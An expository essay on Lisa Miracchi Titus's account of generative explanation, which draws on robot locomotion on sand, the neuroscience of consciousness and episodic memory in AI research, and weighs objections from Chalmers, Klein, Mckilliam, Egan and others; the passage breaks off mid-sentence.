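# Lisa Miracchi Titus on generative explanation, agency and intelligence

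## What a generative explanation is: a robot running on sand

Lisa Miracchi Titus is a philosopher of mind, agency and artificial intelligence. Titus earned a doctorate from Rutgers University in 2014 and then taught at the University of Pennsylvania, where, according to CU Boulder's *Lisa Miracchi*, they were also affiliated with GRASP, the university's robotics laboratory. They later held a tenured post at the University of Denver. According to ConnectSafely's *Lisa Titus*, they now work on AI policy at Meta, which they joined in 2024. They published their 2017 to 2020 papers as Lisa Miracchi.

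Much of Titus's work is about how the pushing, firing and switching of parts in a brain or machine could make something perceive, remember and act for reasons, as people and animals do. She argues that mechanisms can *generate* mental and agential properties without being identical to them. If so, a researcher could have a complete and correct account of a machine's computations and still need an argument that the machine has a mind.

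Titus set out the view in *Generative Explanation in Cognitive Science and the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (2017) and applied it to AI in *A Competence Framework for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019). Titus and the engineers Sonia Roberts and Daniel Koditschek applied it to legged robots in a workshop paper, *Systematizing Gibsonian affordances in robotics* (Roberts, Miracchi and Koditschek 2019), and its journal version, *Examples of Gibsonian Affordances in Legged Robotics Research* (Roberts, Koditschek and Miracchi 2020). The robot studies don't depend on the machines having minds, so they are an easy way to learn how the scheme works.

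### Identity, computation and the three models

On the textbook view, the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its molecules' motion. This is an identity, meaning that the two descriptions refer to the same thing. Reduction explains a higher-level property by finding an identity like this, or at least by deriving everything about the property from lower-level facts. Once we know the identity, we don't need to explain how the molecular motion produces the temperature, because there aren't two separate things to connect.

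Computation is the manipulation of forms according to rules. A pocket calculator turns the pattern for "2 + 3" into the pattern for "5", and its circuits respond only to the patterns. Content is what a mental state or a sentence is about. The calculator's 5 may stand for five sheep or five votes, and the circuits run the same way in both cases. Titus objects to research that assumes, before anyone has tested it, the reductive view that having a certain thought just *is* running a certain computation.

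Their alternative divides an explanation into three descriptions, or models. The *basis model* describes the lower-level features that generate the activity being explained: circuits, code, body, and whatever matters in the surroundings. The *agent model* describes that activity in its own terms, without assuming that each term names something in the basis model. When they don't assume a mind, Titus and the engineers call this an *emergent model* instead. The *generative model*, a term unrelated to generative AI, describes how features in the basis model determine features in the agent model, and therefore which changes to the mechanism would change the activity.

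Roberts and colleagues introduce the scheme with a steam engine that has to run at a constant speed. Suppose an electronic sensor measures the speed and a motor opens or closes the steam valve in response. The size of the correction depends on how far the speed is from its target and how quickly that gap is changing. The emergent model is steady running at the chosen speed. The basis model contains the dynamics of the engine, the valve's influence on them and the properties of the sensor. The generative model is the engineer's stability analysis, which shows mathematically that the engine will settle at the chosen speed, provided the corrections have the right strength and the sensor's error stays within a known percentage.

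The robot's electronics could be replaced with a Watt governor, which the philosopher Tim van Gelder made famous in 1995 as a device that regulates without computing. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and rise, and a linkage narrows the valve. When it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens. The emergent model stays the same, but in the basis model the governor's mechanical equations replace the signal processing.

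The governor example counts against type identity, which is a claim about kinds, but not against token identity, which is a claim about particular cases. Holding a steady speed cannot be the same kind of thing as processing signals from a sensor, since the governor does it without such signals. But this engine's steady running on a particular afternoon could still be nothing over and above its arms, valve and steam.

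### The leg and the sand

The robot is Minitaur, a four-legged machine whose motors drive its legs without gearboxes. The engineers wanted it to scout ahead for geoscientists who study erosion in deserts, but on soft sand its motors quickly overheated. So the emergent model is locomotion over sand using less energy, without going slower.

Minitaur's motors imitate springs, which its legs don't have. Up to a thousand times a second, software reads the leg's length and commands the force that a spring of a chosen stiffness would exert. In a standard hopping controller, the imitated spring is soft while the leg folds on landing. When the leg stops shortening, the software makes the spring stiff and the leg thrusts. On a hard floor, the thrust throws the body upward. On sand, it also drives the foot down. The foot is much lighter than the body (a tenth of the weight in the engineers' simulations),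 so it is deep in the sand before the body begins to rise.

To work out what this costs, Roberts and Koditschek (2018), in *Reactive Velocity Control Reduces Energetic Cost of Jumping*, took over a force law from the physics of granular materials. The force on a sinking foot is

F = k(x) + d(x)v² + m(x)a

where x is the depth of the foot, v its speed and a its acceleration. The term k(x) is a resistance that grows with depth. The term m(x)a comes from a cone of grains that collects under the foot and moves along with it; it is small, and the energy calculation leaves it out. That leaves d(x)v², the drag from grains that the foot has to set in motion. Sand does not spring back, so any energy that goes into it is lost. Power is force times speed, which turns a squared drag into a cubed loss:

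power lost = k(x)v + d(x)v³

To illustrate the drag term alone, with invented numbers, let d be 40 kilograms per metre. A foot sinking at 1 metre per second meets 40 newtons of drag and loses 40 watts. At half the speed it meets 10 newtons, a quarter of the force, and loses 5 watts, an eighth of the power. The slower foot takes twice as long to reach a given depth, so it loses a quarter as much energy to drag on the way down. For the depth term, halving the speed only halves the power.

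The remedy is one extra force. While the leg is extending and the foot is still sinking, the controller adds damping, the sort of resistance that stops a door from slamming. The size of the force is

b × (sinking speed of the foot) × (speed at which the leg is lengthening)

where b is a constant that the engineer picks, and the force acts against the thrust of the imitated spring. The faster the foot digs in, the more the leg holds back.

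Dampers normally waste energy, but this one saves it because the motors produce both the spring and damper forces, with no physical spring or damper. Where the two forces oppose each other, the motors deliver less torque and lose less energy as heat. The foot also sinks less deeply, so the robot takes off from higher up and needs a smaller jump to reach the same height. In the simulations, the standard controller put more than twice as much mechanical energy into a jump and reached almost exactly the same height.

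The simulated saving in battery energy was about 20 percent. Roberts and Koditschek then built a physical leg and hopped it on a motorised platform that imitated soft ground. *Mitigating energy loss in a robot hopping* (Roberts and Koditschek) reports the same 20 percent saving, and up to 50 percent in some conditions. For *Virtual Energy Management for Physical Energy Savings in a Legged Robot Hopping*, Roberts and Koditschek (2021) tested the leg on a box of glass beads and measured energy use by recharging the battery after every 25 jumps. They found smaller savings, of 10 to 15 percent, with no loss of height. In one of the four combinations of foot size and spring stiffness, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. All of these tests used a single leg on a vertical rail, coming straight down on level ground, so they did not test running, which was the goal. In 2021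 a comparison on a whole robot in the desert was still future work.

### Where the explanation is

The cubic loss and the effect of damping on the foot's path explain the energy savings. The savings are not themselves the generative model because, as Roberts and Koditschek point out in the 2021 paper, measuring energy use shows that the two controllers differ but not why. In 2018 they presented part of their account of damping as a plot, with power loss as a surface over the foot's depth and speed. The standard controller's path entered the deep, fast region, where power loss was high, while the damped path mostly stayed out of it.

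The algebra came in 2021. For given velocities of body and foot, and with some simplifying assumptions about the sand, the reduction in power lost is proportional to

b × v_f² × (v_b − v_f)

where v_f is the velocity of the sinking foot and v_b that of the body, counting upward as positive. Damping therefore helps as long as the foot is going down faster than the body, which is what happens when a light foot gets a sudden shove. If the ground is very stiff, or the foot heavier than the body, the body may be the one descending faster. Then the sign flips, and it pays to add energy to the leg instead. A designer can read off from the formula where the trick will fail, including on ground where nobody has tried it. The simulations did similar service for a puzzle in the bead experiments, where turning up b made no detectable difference. Past a certain point in the simulations the motors hit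 their torque limit and extra damping has nothing left to act on; the real motors had probably hit theirs.

The engineers were interested in how much a robot has to represent, where a representation is a model that the control program uses. "Gibsonian" in their titles refers to the psychologist James Gibson, who gave the name *affordance* to an opportunity for action that an agent can perceive in its environment. Here the affordance is footing that takes little energy, which sand offers to a foot that sinks slowly. A robot might exploit this by estimating the stiffness of the ground and planning each step, but the damping controller works from two measurements, the length of the leg and the distance from the body to the ground, which together give the foot's sinking speed. It does not need to detect whether it is on sand, because on rigid ground the foot does not sink and the extra force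 is zero.

The engineers' analysis includes a rather detailed model of sand, but none of it runs on the robot. That counts against the general claim that coping with a complicated environment requires a complicated inner model of it, though only for one fairly simple kind of coping. The other five studies in the 2020 paper cover a six-legged robot that evens out the load on its legs, a small robot whose heading locks as it crosses a row of half-cylinders, a hill climber, a navigator and a machine that rearranges objects. The last two have a stored catalogue of obstacle shapes, and the rearranging machine also follows a plan worked out in advance, so the authors accept representations but recommend using them sparingly.

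Titus developed the framework for intentional behaviour, meaning behaviour that involves aims and content. In the workshop paper, Roberts and colleagues say they "do not insist" on interpreting robots' behaviour this way, so using the framework doesn't require saying that the robot is *trying* to save energy. This seems right, because the emergent model for the sand case includes energy and speed but nothing that has content.

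### Is this ordinary mechanistic explanation?

A sceptic could object that this method isn't new. Engineers were deriving behaviour from descriptions of parts and the forces between them long before 2017, and philosophers already call this mechanistic explanation. The sceptic could go further and call the sand case a textbook *reduction*, because energy per jump is already a mechanical quantity and can be calculated from the masses, the force law and the controller. That would leave nothing for a special generative relation to account for.

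The sceptic is correct about this case. The scheme adds only a way to organise the research, but this is useful. Stating the target separately lets a researcher see which projects are rivals. Wider feet compete with damping because they are another way to get a robot across sand using less energy. Some earlier controllers learned the properties of the ground and used them to plan jumps, but they aimed to reach a specified height, so they don't compete with the damping controller. Stating the target separately also keeps researchers from defining coping with sand as having an accurate model of it, and then marking down any robot that lacks one.

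The emergent model in one explanation can be part of the basis model in another, so whether a description counts as "basis" or "emergent" depends on the question. In the object-moving study, controllers for the separate legs together make the robot steer like a unicycle. That unicycle-like motion is the emergent model for someone studying the legs, and part of the basis model for someone studying how the robot finds its way around obstacles.

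A careful mechanist could accept all of this. Looking for the parts responsible for a phenomenon already requires saying what the phenomenon is, and mechanisms also nest inside one another. The scheme mostly adds discipline, because it requires an explicit derivation where an engineer might have been content with a measured 20 percent.

The robot case doesn't need irreducibility either. Even if efficient travel over sand just is a certain pattern of forces and motions, every equation above still holds and the controller saves the same energy. *A Competence Framework for Artificial Intelligence Research* describes the agent model as "nonreductive", which can be read as a rule of method or as a claim about the world. As a rule of method, it means that researchers should not assume at the outset that the activity is identical to anything in the basis model. The steam engine and the robots show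 why that rule is useful. As a claim about the world, it means that no such identity exists, and the robots provide no evidence for that, because a complete mechanical derivation leaves out nothing about a foot sinking into sand. Evidence would have to come from activities that we describe in terms of content or experience, where someone can at least argue that such a derivation would leave something out.

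## Consciousness: what findings about the brain explain

Experience is an obvious candidate for something that a mechanical derivation would leave out. In the mid-1990s the philosopher David Chalmers divided the problems about consciousness into easy ones and a hard one. The easy problems include how a brain tells stimuli apart, sorts them into categories and produces a verbal report about them. He called these problems easy because each concerns a function, and describing a mechanism can show how it performs a function, though he did not expect quick answers. The *hard problem* is why performing these functions comes with any experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* describes it as the problem of why any physical state is conscious rather than nonconscious. For example, someone could know exactly how the nervous system detects a burn and pulls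 the hand away, and still ask why the burn hurts.

Chalmers applies a demanding standard here, on which a reductive explanation succeeds only if the lower-level facts logically entail the higher-level ones. An ideal reasoner who knew the lower-level facts could then work out the higher-level ones. The explanation of the robot leg meets this standard, because the energy used in a jump can be calculated from the mechanics. No such calculation seems to lead from facts about neurons to how a burn feels, or to the fact that it feels like anything.

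Titus responded in *Generative Explanation in Cognitive Science and the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (2017). This account of the paper is second-hand, based on Titus's other remarks and on philosophers who discuss it. According to Mckilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, Titus argues that consciousness is hard to explain in Chalmers's sense only if explaining it means showing that facts about the brain entail it. Successful explanations in biology and the mind sciences often fall well short of entailment. They cite *difference-makers*, features whose change would change the thing to be explained, and researchers use these features to predict and control it. By that standard, there is no deep barrier to explaining consciousness. Taylor (2016), in *Explanation and the Explanatory Gap*, had already argued that deductive explanation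 deserves no privilege here, so whether there is a gap depends on the kind of explanation someone wants.

Titus does not think that neuroscience alone can explain consciousness. In a 2016 Quartz interview, *Science can’t totally explain consciousness, and it never will*, they said that "you won't understand consciousness just by looking at neural facts", because experience also gives us a perspective on the world. They also distinguished the question of how it is that we are conscious from that of what difference consciousness makes to how we act. They objected that many neuroscientific theories identify a causal role for consciousness in neural or computational terms, as if that answered both questions.

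### Changing an experience by stimulating the brain

*A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle* (Mckilliam, 2024) uses as an example a 2014 study by Rangarajan and colleagues of epilepsy patients whose medical screening included direct electrical stimulation of the brain. The researchers told patients to attend to a particular person, face or object, then passed a current through a chosen spot in the cortex and asked what had changed. At certain spots in the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, the current changed how faces looked without affecting the rest of the patient's experience.

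A later study, *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, repeated the result in new patients and again found that the right side of the brain matters more for reports of distorted faces. Stimulation also had stronger effects at some face-selective sites than at others, although the researchers tested too few sites towards the front to be sure about those. So even when a site responds selectively to faces, it may be unclear whether altering it would change anyone's experience of a face.

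That is the contrast between a correlate and a difference-maker. X makes a difference to Y if someone could, in principle, change Y by intervening on X while holding every other influence on Y fixed. Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, point out that a correlation relates two things, whereas difference-making relates four. Brain state R₁, rather than R₂, makes the person have experience E₁, rather than E₂. In the example, applying current to that patch of cortex, rather than not applying it, makes the face look distorted rather than normal.

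Since the early 1990s, most neuroscientists who study consciousness have described their goal as finding its *neural correlates*. The standard definition requires more than correlation. A brain state N is the neural correlate of an experience C if N is *minimally sufficient* for C, meaning that N guarantees C and no smaller part of N does. A favourite candidate for the experience of faces is the fusiform face area, which becomes more active when someone sees a face. But nobody thinks that a face area cut out of a brain and kept active in a dish would see faces. At most, its activity suffices for the experience when it is part of an awake, working brain.

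Defenders of the definition reply that the face area is only the "core" correlate, the part that distinguishes one experience from another, and that the "total" correlate is sufficient for the experience. As Klein and colleagues observe, defenders who say this concede that researchers are looking for something other than what the definition describes. Comparing a person who sees a face with a person who sees a house shows how the two cases differ but misses any activity that both experiences need, so it cannot identify a sufficient condition for either.

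Looking for one sufficient state per experience also encourages researchers to overlook combinations. Klein and colleagues imagine someone who has smoked marijuana and believes the police are at the door. The belief and the drug together produce a suffocating paranoia that neither would produce alone. Researchers don't need to decide which is the real correlate and which is background, since changing either would change the experience.

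As Mckilliam notes, both Titus and Klein and colleagues point out that difference-making is neutral about what consciousness is. A philosopher who identifies experiences with brain states can agree that current in the fusiform gyrus changes how faces look, and so can a dualist, who thinks that experiences are not physical. This neutrality is an advantage for researchers, who can continue their work without settling what consciousness is. But it also means that no number of difference-makers would show that Titus's own view is correct, namely that the brain generates experience without being identical to it.

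### Does generation run only one way?

To study how rats remember places, some researchers put rats in a familiar maze and recorded activity in the hippocampus. Others suppressed the hippocampus and found that the rats navigated worse. The philosopher Carl Craver built an account of mechanisms on pairs of experiments like these. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises his 2007 proposal that a component belongs to the mechanism for an activity if it is a part of the thing engaged in that activity, and if the component and the activity are *mutually manipulable*. This means that changing either one changes the other.

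Titus agrees that scientists manipulate mental features to detect neural ones. In a note to the 2019 paper on AI research, Titus says that their 2017 paper argues against Craver's reading of these experiments in order to preserve the asymmetry of generation. On their view, the brain, together with whatever else belongs in the basis model, generates the experience, and the experience does not generate the brain activity.

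One reading, which may not be Titus's own, would preserve the asymmetry on the grounds that nobody can adjust a person's experience directly. The experimenter shows a picture of a face, light reaches the eyes, brain activity changes, and the person sees a face. A scan then shows which activity goes with seeing faces, but it does not follow that the experience produced the activity. Experience may still affect the brain later, as when fear makes someone run. That would be ordinary causation over time, which is compatible with the brain having generated the fear.

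Baumgartner and Casini also criticized Craver's test, objecting in 2017 that the manipulations it requires are impossible, because one of the two things is part of the other and nobody can change them independently. This objection is a problem for Craver but gives Titus little support, since it gives no reason to think that the relation runs only from part to whole.

The asymmetry is important because identity is symmetric. If a pain is a certain pattern of firing, then neither generates the other, and a change in one is a change in the other. A one-way relation therefore rules out identity, which difference-making alone does not do. This inference goes beyond Titus's note, but it shows where the step from a method to a claim about the world occurs. The experiments don't seem able to justify that step, because someone who identifies pains with patterns of firing would expect exactly the results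 neuroscientists get, whether they start with the brain or with the pain.

### Which difference-makers belong in the explanation

The science of consciousness looks too easy if it only has to find things that make a difference to experience, since a well-lit banana makes a difference to whether someone experiences yellow. Klein and colleagues offer two responses. The conservative one admits only *constitutive* difference-makers, those that make up the experience at the time, and excludes mere causes. They suggest that Titus's generative relations could be read as an instance of this approach. The liberal one, which they prefer, admits all difference-makers and ranks them. The banana ranks low because many changes to it don't alter the colour experience, and because it makes no difference to someone who is distracted. A colour-processing area of the cortex ranks higher because it has a tighter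 connection with the experience.

The conservative label fits Titus only in part. Titus needs some distinction between generating an experience and merely causing it. Otherwise, a banana would count as generating the experience of yellow. But Klein and colleagues add that constitutive difference-makers are "presumably neural", and Titus does not presume this. Titus's basis models can include the body and the surroundings, and the 2019 paper leaves open how far these help to constitute perception. Titus shares a method with Klein and colleagues and, like them, refuses to start from an identity, but does not share the liberal policy. That policy does not require Titus's view that experience is irreducible.

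Mckilliam keeps the distinction between causes and constituents and uses Craver's test to draw it. Changing a picture of a face changes the experience, but interfering with the experience does not change the picture, so the picture is only a cause. The face area passes the test because stimulating it alters the experience and bringing about the experience alters its activity. Mckilliam treats the test as a fallible guide. Lesions to a rat's motor cortex impair its performance in a maze, and running the maze engages the motor cortex, but this doesn't make the motor cortex part of spatial memory. The rat may remember the way but be unable to walk it. Likewise, damage that prevents a person from reporting an experience may leave the experience intact.

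The test matters for a current dispute over the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Both sides have asked whether consciousness can occur without it, because the definition by minimal sufficiency excludes anything unnecessary. Mckilliam compares the prefrontal cortex to a turbocharger. Many cars run without one, but when a car has one, the engine drives the turbocharger and the turbocharger boosts the engine, so a mechanic would count it as part of how that car works. The prefrontal cortex seems to interact with overall states of consciousness in a similar way. Stimulating it with a drug can rouse rats from anaesthesia, and anaesthetics change its activity in people.

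Mckilliam is closer to Titus than Klein and colleagues are on the need to separate constituents from causes, but further from Titus on how to separate them. Mckilliam identifies constituents using the same two-way results that Titus wants to reinterpret. Titus could still accept these results as evidence about which parts of the brain are involved, as long as nobody infers from them that the relation itself is two-way.

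### Why any experience at all?

Even if neuroscientists had a complete list of difference-makers, it might not explain why those features of the brain generate any experience. A comparison with the robot study, which the papers above do not make, sharpens this objection. The stimulation result, like the measured energy saving, shows that an intervention works but not why, and it comes with no equivalent of the formula for power lost in sand, which helps explain the saving.

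Better neuroscience could narrow this gap. Klein and colleagues consider the possibility that the brain represents each face as a weighted mixture of standard components, so that changing one weight makes a face look older and changing another makes it look more masculine or feminine. Anyone who knew this code could predict how an unfamiliar face would look to a patient, much as the sand formula can be applied to untested ground. That would explain well why a person experiences one face rather than another.

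It would not explain why the person experiences a face rather than nothing, because the brain can also represent faces unconsciously. Neuroscientists disagree about what has to be added. Some think the representation becomes conscious when it is integrated with activity in and around the prefrontal cortex, and others think integration among sensory areas at the back of the brain is enough. Such a difference-maker would explain why this state is conscious rather than unconscious. That sounds very like what Chalmers wants explained, but he could still ask why that kind of integration brings experience with it.

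Klein and colleagues accept that identifying difference-makers does not explain why they make the difference they do, and they leave that explanation to a second stage of research. Geneticists first catalogued which genes affect which traits, and the theory of DNA and transcription later explained why those connections hold. Knowing how cells read DNA makes it intelligible that a mutation changes the colour of a fly's eye. The comparison is encouraging about the method, but it assumes that a theory could make experience intelligible in the same way, which Chalmers doubts.

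A note in Titus's 2019 paper refers back to the 2017 arguments for applying difference-making to consciousness but adds no separate reply to this objection. On Mckilliam's account of those arguments, the natural response is that the objector has brought back the demand for entailment. Mckilliam gives reasons to resist that demand, or at least the wish for a satisfying feeling that often accompanies it. A four-year-old who is correctly told that snowflakes have six sides because of the angles in a water molecule may feel none the wiser, but she may feel that she understands if told that elves make them and like the number six. People once found demonic possession a satisfying explanation of mental illness. Philosophers of science therefore largely agree that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

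This argument works against anyone who rejects a theory of consciousness merely because it still leaves them puzzled. Mckilliam acknowledges that it sidesteps the hard problem without solving it. Elsewhere in science, higher-level facts seem to follow from the underlying mechanisms, even when nobody writes out the derivation. Facts about experience don't seem to follow in this way, and one can find that strange without requiring scientists to make it seem less strange.

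The apparent lack of entailment is also the best evidence in this area for Titus's claim that experience is not identical to its mechanisms, but philosophers disagree about what it shows. Some think the derivation seems to be missing because we have two very different ways of thinking about a single thing. Others blame the limits of human intelligence. Titus's argument about explanation does not rule out either suggestion. It lets scientists explain consciousness without first settling whether it is something over and above the brain, and people who think it isn't can accept the argument too.

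Mckilliam would rather researchers focus on measurement. To find out whether a feature makes a difference to experience, they have to be able to tell when experience has changed. Rangarajan and colleagues could ask their patients, but nobody can ask an infant or a garden snail, and there is no agreed way to tell whether an artificial system is conscious. One remedy is to follow the inventors of the thermometer, who started from sensations of hot and cold and then built instruments that could correct those sensations. Researchers would start with people who can report their experiences and look for abilities that accompany the reports, such as quickly noticing that a learned pattern no longer holds. If fish had the same cluster of abilities, and lost them under the same conditions as people do, that would be evidence of experience in fish. Mckilliam doubts, though, that consciousness will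 turn out to be a single thing, as temperature did.

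## Episodic memory: why the right computation may not be remembering

One of Titus's examples in *A Competence Framework for Artificial Intelligence Research* is episodic memory, the recall of events one has lived through, such as a sister's wedding. Knowing that Paris is in France is different, because a person can know it without remembering the experience of learning it.

The paper discusses research into "artificial minded intelligence", which aims to build a machine that has a mind in the same sense as humans and animals do. Most AI research aims only at useful tools, and Titus doesn't object to that. Titus sets three desiderata for a framework to guide the more ambitious research, and argues that existing work falls short of them. The argument relies mostly on two of these desiderata, that the framework should allow for minds to follow generalisations of their own and that it should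 let researchers test claims about how minds depend on computations.

Titus rejects what they call the *definitional* method, which identifies a mental process with a computation at the outset. Researchers who use neural networks often do this too. They may spread a mental state across many units, but they still treat the resulting pattern as the mental state, usually without comment. In the *generative* method, researchers describe the computation in the basis model and the remembering in the agent model, then try to discover how the two are related.

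### Remembering by definition

In 2007 the neuroscientists Demis Hassabis and Eleanor Maguire proposed that episodic memory depends on *scene construction*, in which the brain assembles stored elements into a coherent scene and holds it in mind. They proposed that the same process lets people imagine events that never happened. With colleagues, they had asked five people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus to imagine new experiences, such as lying on a beach. Four described disconnected fragments instead of a scene. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* presents a later computer model based on a similar idea. In this model, the hippocampus records events and replays them to train networks in the cortex, which can recombine what they have learned for either memory or imagination.

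Suppose engineers build a robot that constructs scenes exactly as Hassabis and Maguire describe. If remembering is defined as this computation, the robot remembers, and no further test could show otherwise.

A rival view in 2007 was that recall depends on *self-projection*, the ability to place oneself at another time. The engineers could investigate this by building a second robot with the same scene constructor and a way of keeping track of its own past. Perhaps only the second robot could reliably tell what had happened to it from what it had merely pictured. That would be some reason to say that only the second robot remembers. But both robots remember according to the definition, so the engineers would have to treat the difference as inessential to remembering. Hassabis and Maguire might well welcome the experiment, since scene construction also produces imaginings and something else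 has to mark a scene as a memory.

A defender of the definitional method could point out that identities are hypotheses like any other. Chemists proposed that water is H₂O and would have dropped the idea if the evidence had gone against it. They could test it because they could recognise water without mentioning its composition. To test whether remembering is a certain computation, researchers need a description of remembering that doesn't mention the computation, and an agent model is such a description. Titus can therefore allow researchers to propose that remembering is a certain computation, as long as they don't assume it.

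Titus says in a note that her conclusion is limited. Hassabis and Maguire's account may be right, but there may also be rivals worth investigating, and a method that assumes their account is right cannot assess those rivals. The question is still open. In *GENESIS*, D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues (2025) offer a new model of how memory for events interacts with general knowledge, and note that neuroscience still lacks a single computational framework for the main findings about both. In *Synthesizing the temporal self*, Prescott and Dominey (2024) emphasise that people experience episodic memories as belonging to a self that persists in time, which is closer to the self-projection view.

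AI researchers also use the term "episodic memory" for something much simpler. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of the mid-2010s stored its recent moves and their results, then trained on random samples from the store. A 2017 review by Hassabis and colleagues compared this store with the hippocampus, which replays recent activity during rest. Titus points out that the review's discussion of episodic memory doesn't use Hassabis and Maguire's own theory. Replaying old moves and constructing scenes are quite different computations, and a researcher who defines remembering as one of them can't ask which is closer to what people do. Boyle and Blomkvist (2024) take up that question in *Elements of episodic memory* and find that AI systems of this kind have some key features of episodic memory but differ from it in important respects. That finding makes sense only if "episodic memory" is not just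 a name for whatever the systems compute.

### Watching for predators

Titus also considers watching for predators, which, unlike memory, doesn't even seem to happen inside the head. A sparrow watching for hawks turns its head and scans the sky. If someone kept the sparrow's brain alive in a dish and fed it the same signals, it might run the same computations, but it would not be watching for hawks, since it would have no way of spotting one.

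Titus argues that once researchers describe what the whole agent is doing separately from what it computes, they have no reason to put remembering in a different category from foraging or flying. They can ask to what extent the body and surroundings are part of each activity, and the answer may vary. The surroundings can also affect an activity without being part of it. For example, animals tend to be less watchful in large groups, but a computationalist can say that group size is just another input to the brain.

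The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that a mind can extend beyond the head, for example into a notebook that someone with a poor memory relies on. A computationalist who agrees with Clark could say that watching for predators *is* a computation that runs through the brain, the eyes and the scene in front of them. Titus accepts that someone might defend this view, but argues that it needs a defence and that researchers shouldn't hold it merely because their method defines mental activities as computations.

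### From the right computation to the wrong conclusion

In *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research* (2020), Titus goes beyond advice about method. The frame problem began as a technical puzzle about how to state in logic what an action changes without listing everything it leaves alone. Titus means the broader problem of getting a machine to use relevant information as competently as an intelligent agent does. They think that the usual approach fails because computations and mental processes differ in kind. Applied to memory, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

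1. A memory of a wedding has content: it is about that wedding.
2. Content relates the person who remembers to something outside them.
3. A computation depends only on forms inside the system, whatever those forms are about.
4. So two systems could run the same computation while only one of them stood in the right relation to the wedding.
5. So running the right computation does not guarantee remembering.

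This example, which is not from Titus's papers, illustrates the fourth step. A robot attends a wedding, and engineers then copy everything it has stored onto a new, identical robot. When asked about the cake, both robots run the same computation and give the same answer. But only the first robot was at the wedding, so at most one of them remembers the cake.

This seems to me a sound argument about remembering, but it shows less about minds than one might expect.

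The second robot might still have the impression of remembering the cake, which is also a mental state. A copied human brain would be in the same position, so the argument gives no reason to think silicon is less able than neurons to support mental states.

The philosopher John Searle drew a related distinction between simulating a process and duplicating it. A computer simulation of a storm reproduces the storm's pattern but produces no rain. Searle was arguing against what he called strong AI, the idea that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" (quoted in *Philosophy of AI*).

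Chalmers, who posed the hard problem of consciousness, thinks that minds are unlike storms in this respect. In his 2011 account, a system implements a computation when the causal relations among its parts mirror the computation's formal structure. He thinks that a mind depends only on this causal pattern, whereas digestion also depends on particular chemicals, so reproducing a stomach's causal pattern digests nothing. If surgeons replaced someone's neurons one at a time with chips that did the same job, he finds it implausible that the person's experience would fade while they went on insisting that nothing had changed. If he is right, a computer that reproduced the causal pattern would duplicate the mind.

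Titus considers this account of implementation too permissive because it implies that every system implements some computation. They also reply that a system that duplicates a computation in Chalmers's sense duplicates only abstract structure, so if the process to be explained involves content, the system may still only simulate it. Chalmers partly agrees, since he says his account does not cover relational activities such as perceiving an object or watching for predators. Titus and Chalmers still disagree about whether anything mental is left once relations to the outside world are set aside, and whether structure is enough for it, and the wedding example doesn't help to settle either question.

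### Does content do any causal work?

Titus holds that intelligent agents respond to content as such, whereas a computer can respond only to the forms that carry it. Their example is the rule that people bring a gift when a colleague invites them to dinner. The invitation may come by email or in conversation, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the host's child. In another situation, the same words could be a request for advice on how to invite somebody else, and a person buying the same bottle could be planning to keep it. Titus concludes that a reliable rule connects invitations with gifts, but none connects particular sights and sounds with particular movements.

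This shows that a rule about sights and sounds would be hopelessly complicated to write down. A computation might still be able to follow it, since computers can also give one response to inputs that have little in common physically. Titus supported the argument by pointing out that AI at the time did well on narrow tasks but transferred poorly to new ones. That support is much weaker now that language models recognise an invitation in almost any wording.

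The point about relations still holds, because whether a message is an invitation depends on what the colleague meant, and nothing inside the guest determines that. But a guest who misreads a request for advice as an invitation will also go to the wine shop. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher whose version of computationalism Titus mainly has in mind, would take this to show that behaviour depends on how the guest represents the message, not on what it really was. Titus could answer that the mistake is a failed exercise of an ability that normally responds to real invitations, so we understand the mistake by reference to cases where the ability succeeds.

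Other philosophers have tried to give content a causal role without giving up computationalism. Michael Rescorla argued in 2014 that content is a cause if changing the content of a computational state would change what happens next. Titus doubts that the argument works, but adds that it wouldn't help much even if it did. Rescorla accepts that describing mental states in terms of form is enough to capture their causal roles. So he still rules out causal generalisations about minds that have no equivalent in terms of form, a possibility Titus wants researchers to take seriously.

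Christopher Peacocke instead proposed in 1994 that some computations inherently involve content. Titus replies that engineers can't readily build such computations, because specifying one requires saying what its states are about. AI research relies on the formal kind because engineers know how to implement it in hardware. Peacocke hopes for a theory of how formal computation, in the right context, determines the content-involving kind. Titus is happy for readers to treat the generative method as a way of pursuing that project. Much of their disagreement is thus about which kind to call "computation".

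Frances Egan's challenge is harder to accommodate. In a 2014 paper, she argued that the only content a computational theory strictly needs is mathematical. A theory of vision might explain how part of the brain computes a function from one set of numbers to another. Saying that the result represents the edge of a table is an informal *gloss*, which helps people see how the computation relates to sight. Her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, extends this approach to mental representation in general. On her account, a state can count as a representation without standing in any special relation to what it represents, and our explanatory purposes guide which content we give it.

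In the 2019 paper, Titus agrees with Egan that current computational research has no rigorous method for assigning content, but is more optimistic that an empirical explanation of content is possible. If Egan's later view is right, however, there may be no further property for the basis model to generate, and the agent model would contain our gloss instead of the fact about the agent that Titus wants. The wedding example would also lose some force, because although the two robots would still have different histories, it would be partly up to us whether that difference mattered to what their states were about.

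Titus's best positive case for irreducible higher-level causes is thermoregulation, the way an animal keeps its temperature within bounds. If one mechanism fails, another usually compensates, so the failure rarely endangers the animal, whereas a failure to thermoregulate can kill it. Titus infers that thermoregulation, with its own causes and effects, is not identical to the mechanisms beneath it. The example shows that thermoregulation isn't identical to any single mechanism, such as sweating or shivering, but it could still be identical to the whole coordinated system. A computationalist can likewise say that a mind could be identical to the whole organised computation.

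These objections don't affect the advice about method, but they cast doubt on Titus's further claim that remembering is not a computation. Even if that claim is true, it does not rule out machine minds. Titus expects computation to be an important part of what generates intelligence, and is optimistic that engineers will eventually build agents that make genuine use of meaning.

### Competence, and what it takes to try

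An agent model has to describe intelligent behaviour precisely enough for researchers to measure it. Titus proposes to do this in terms of *competence*, an agent's reliable ability to succeed at what it is trying to do. An agent is competent at doing A when

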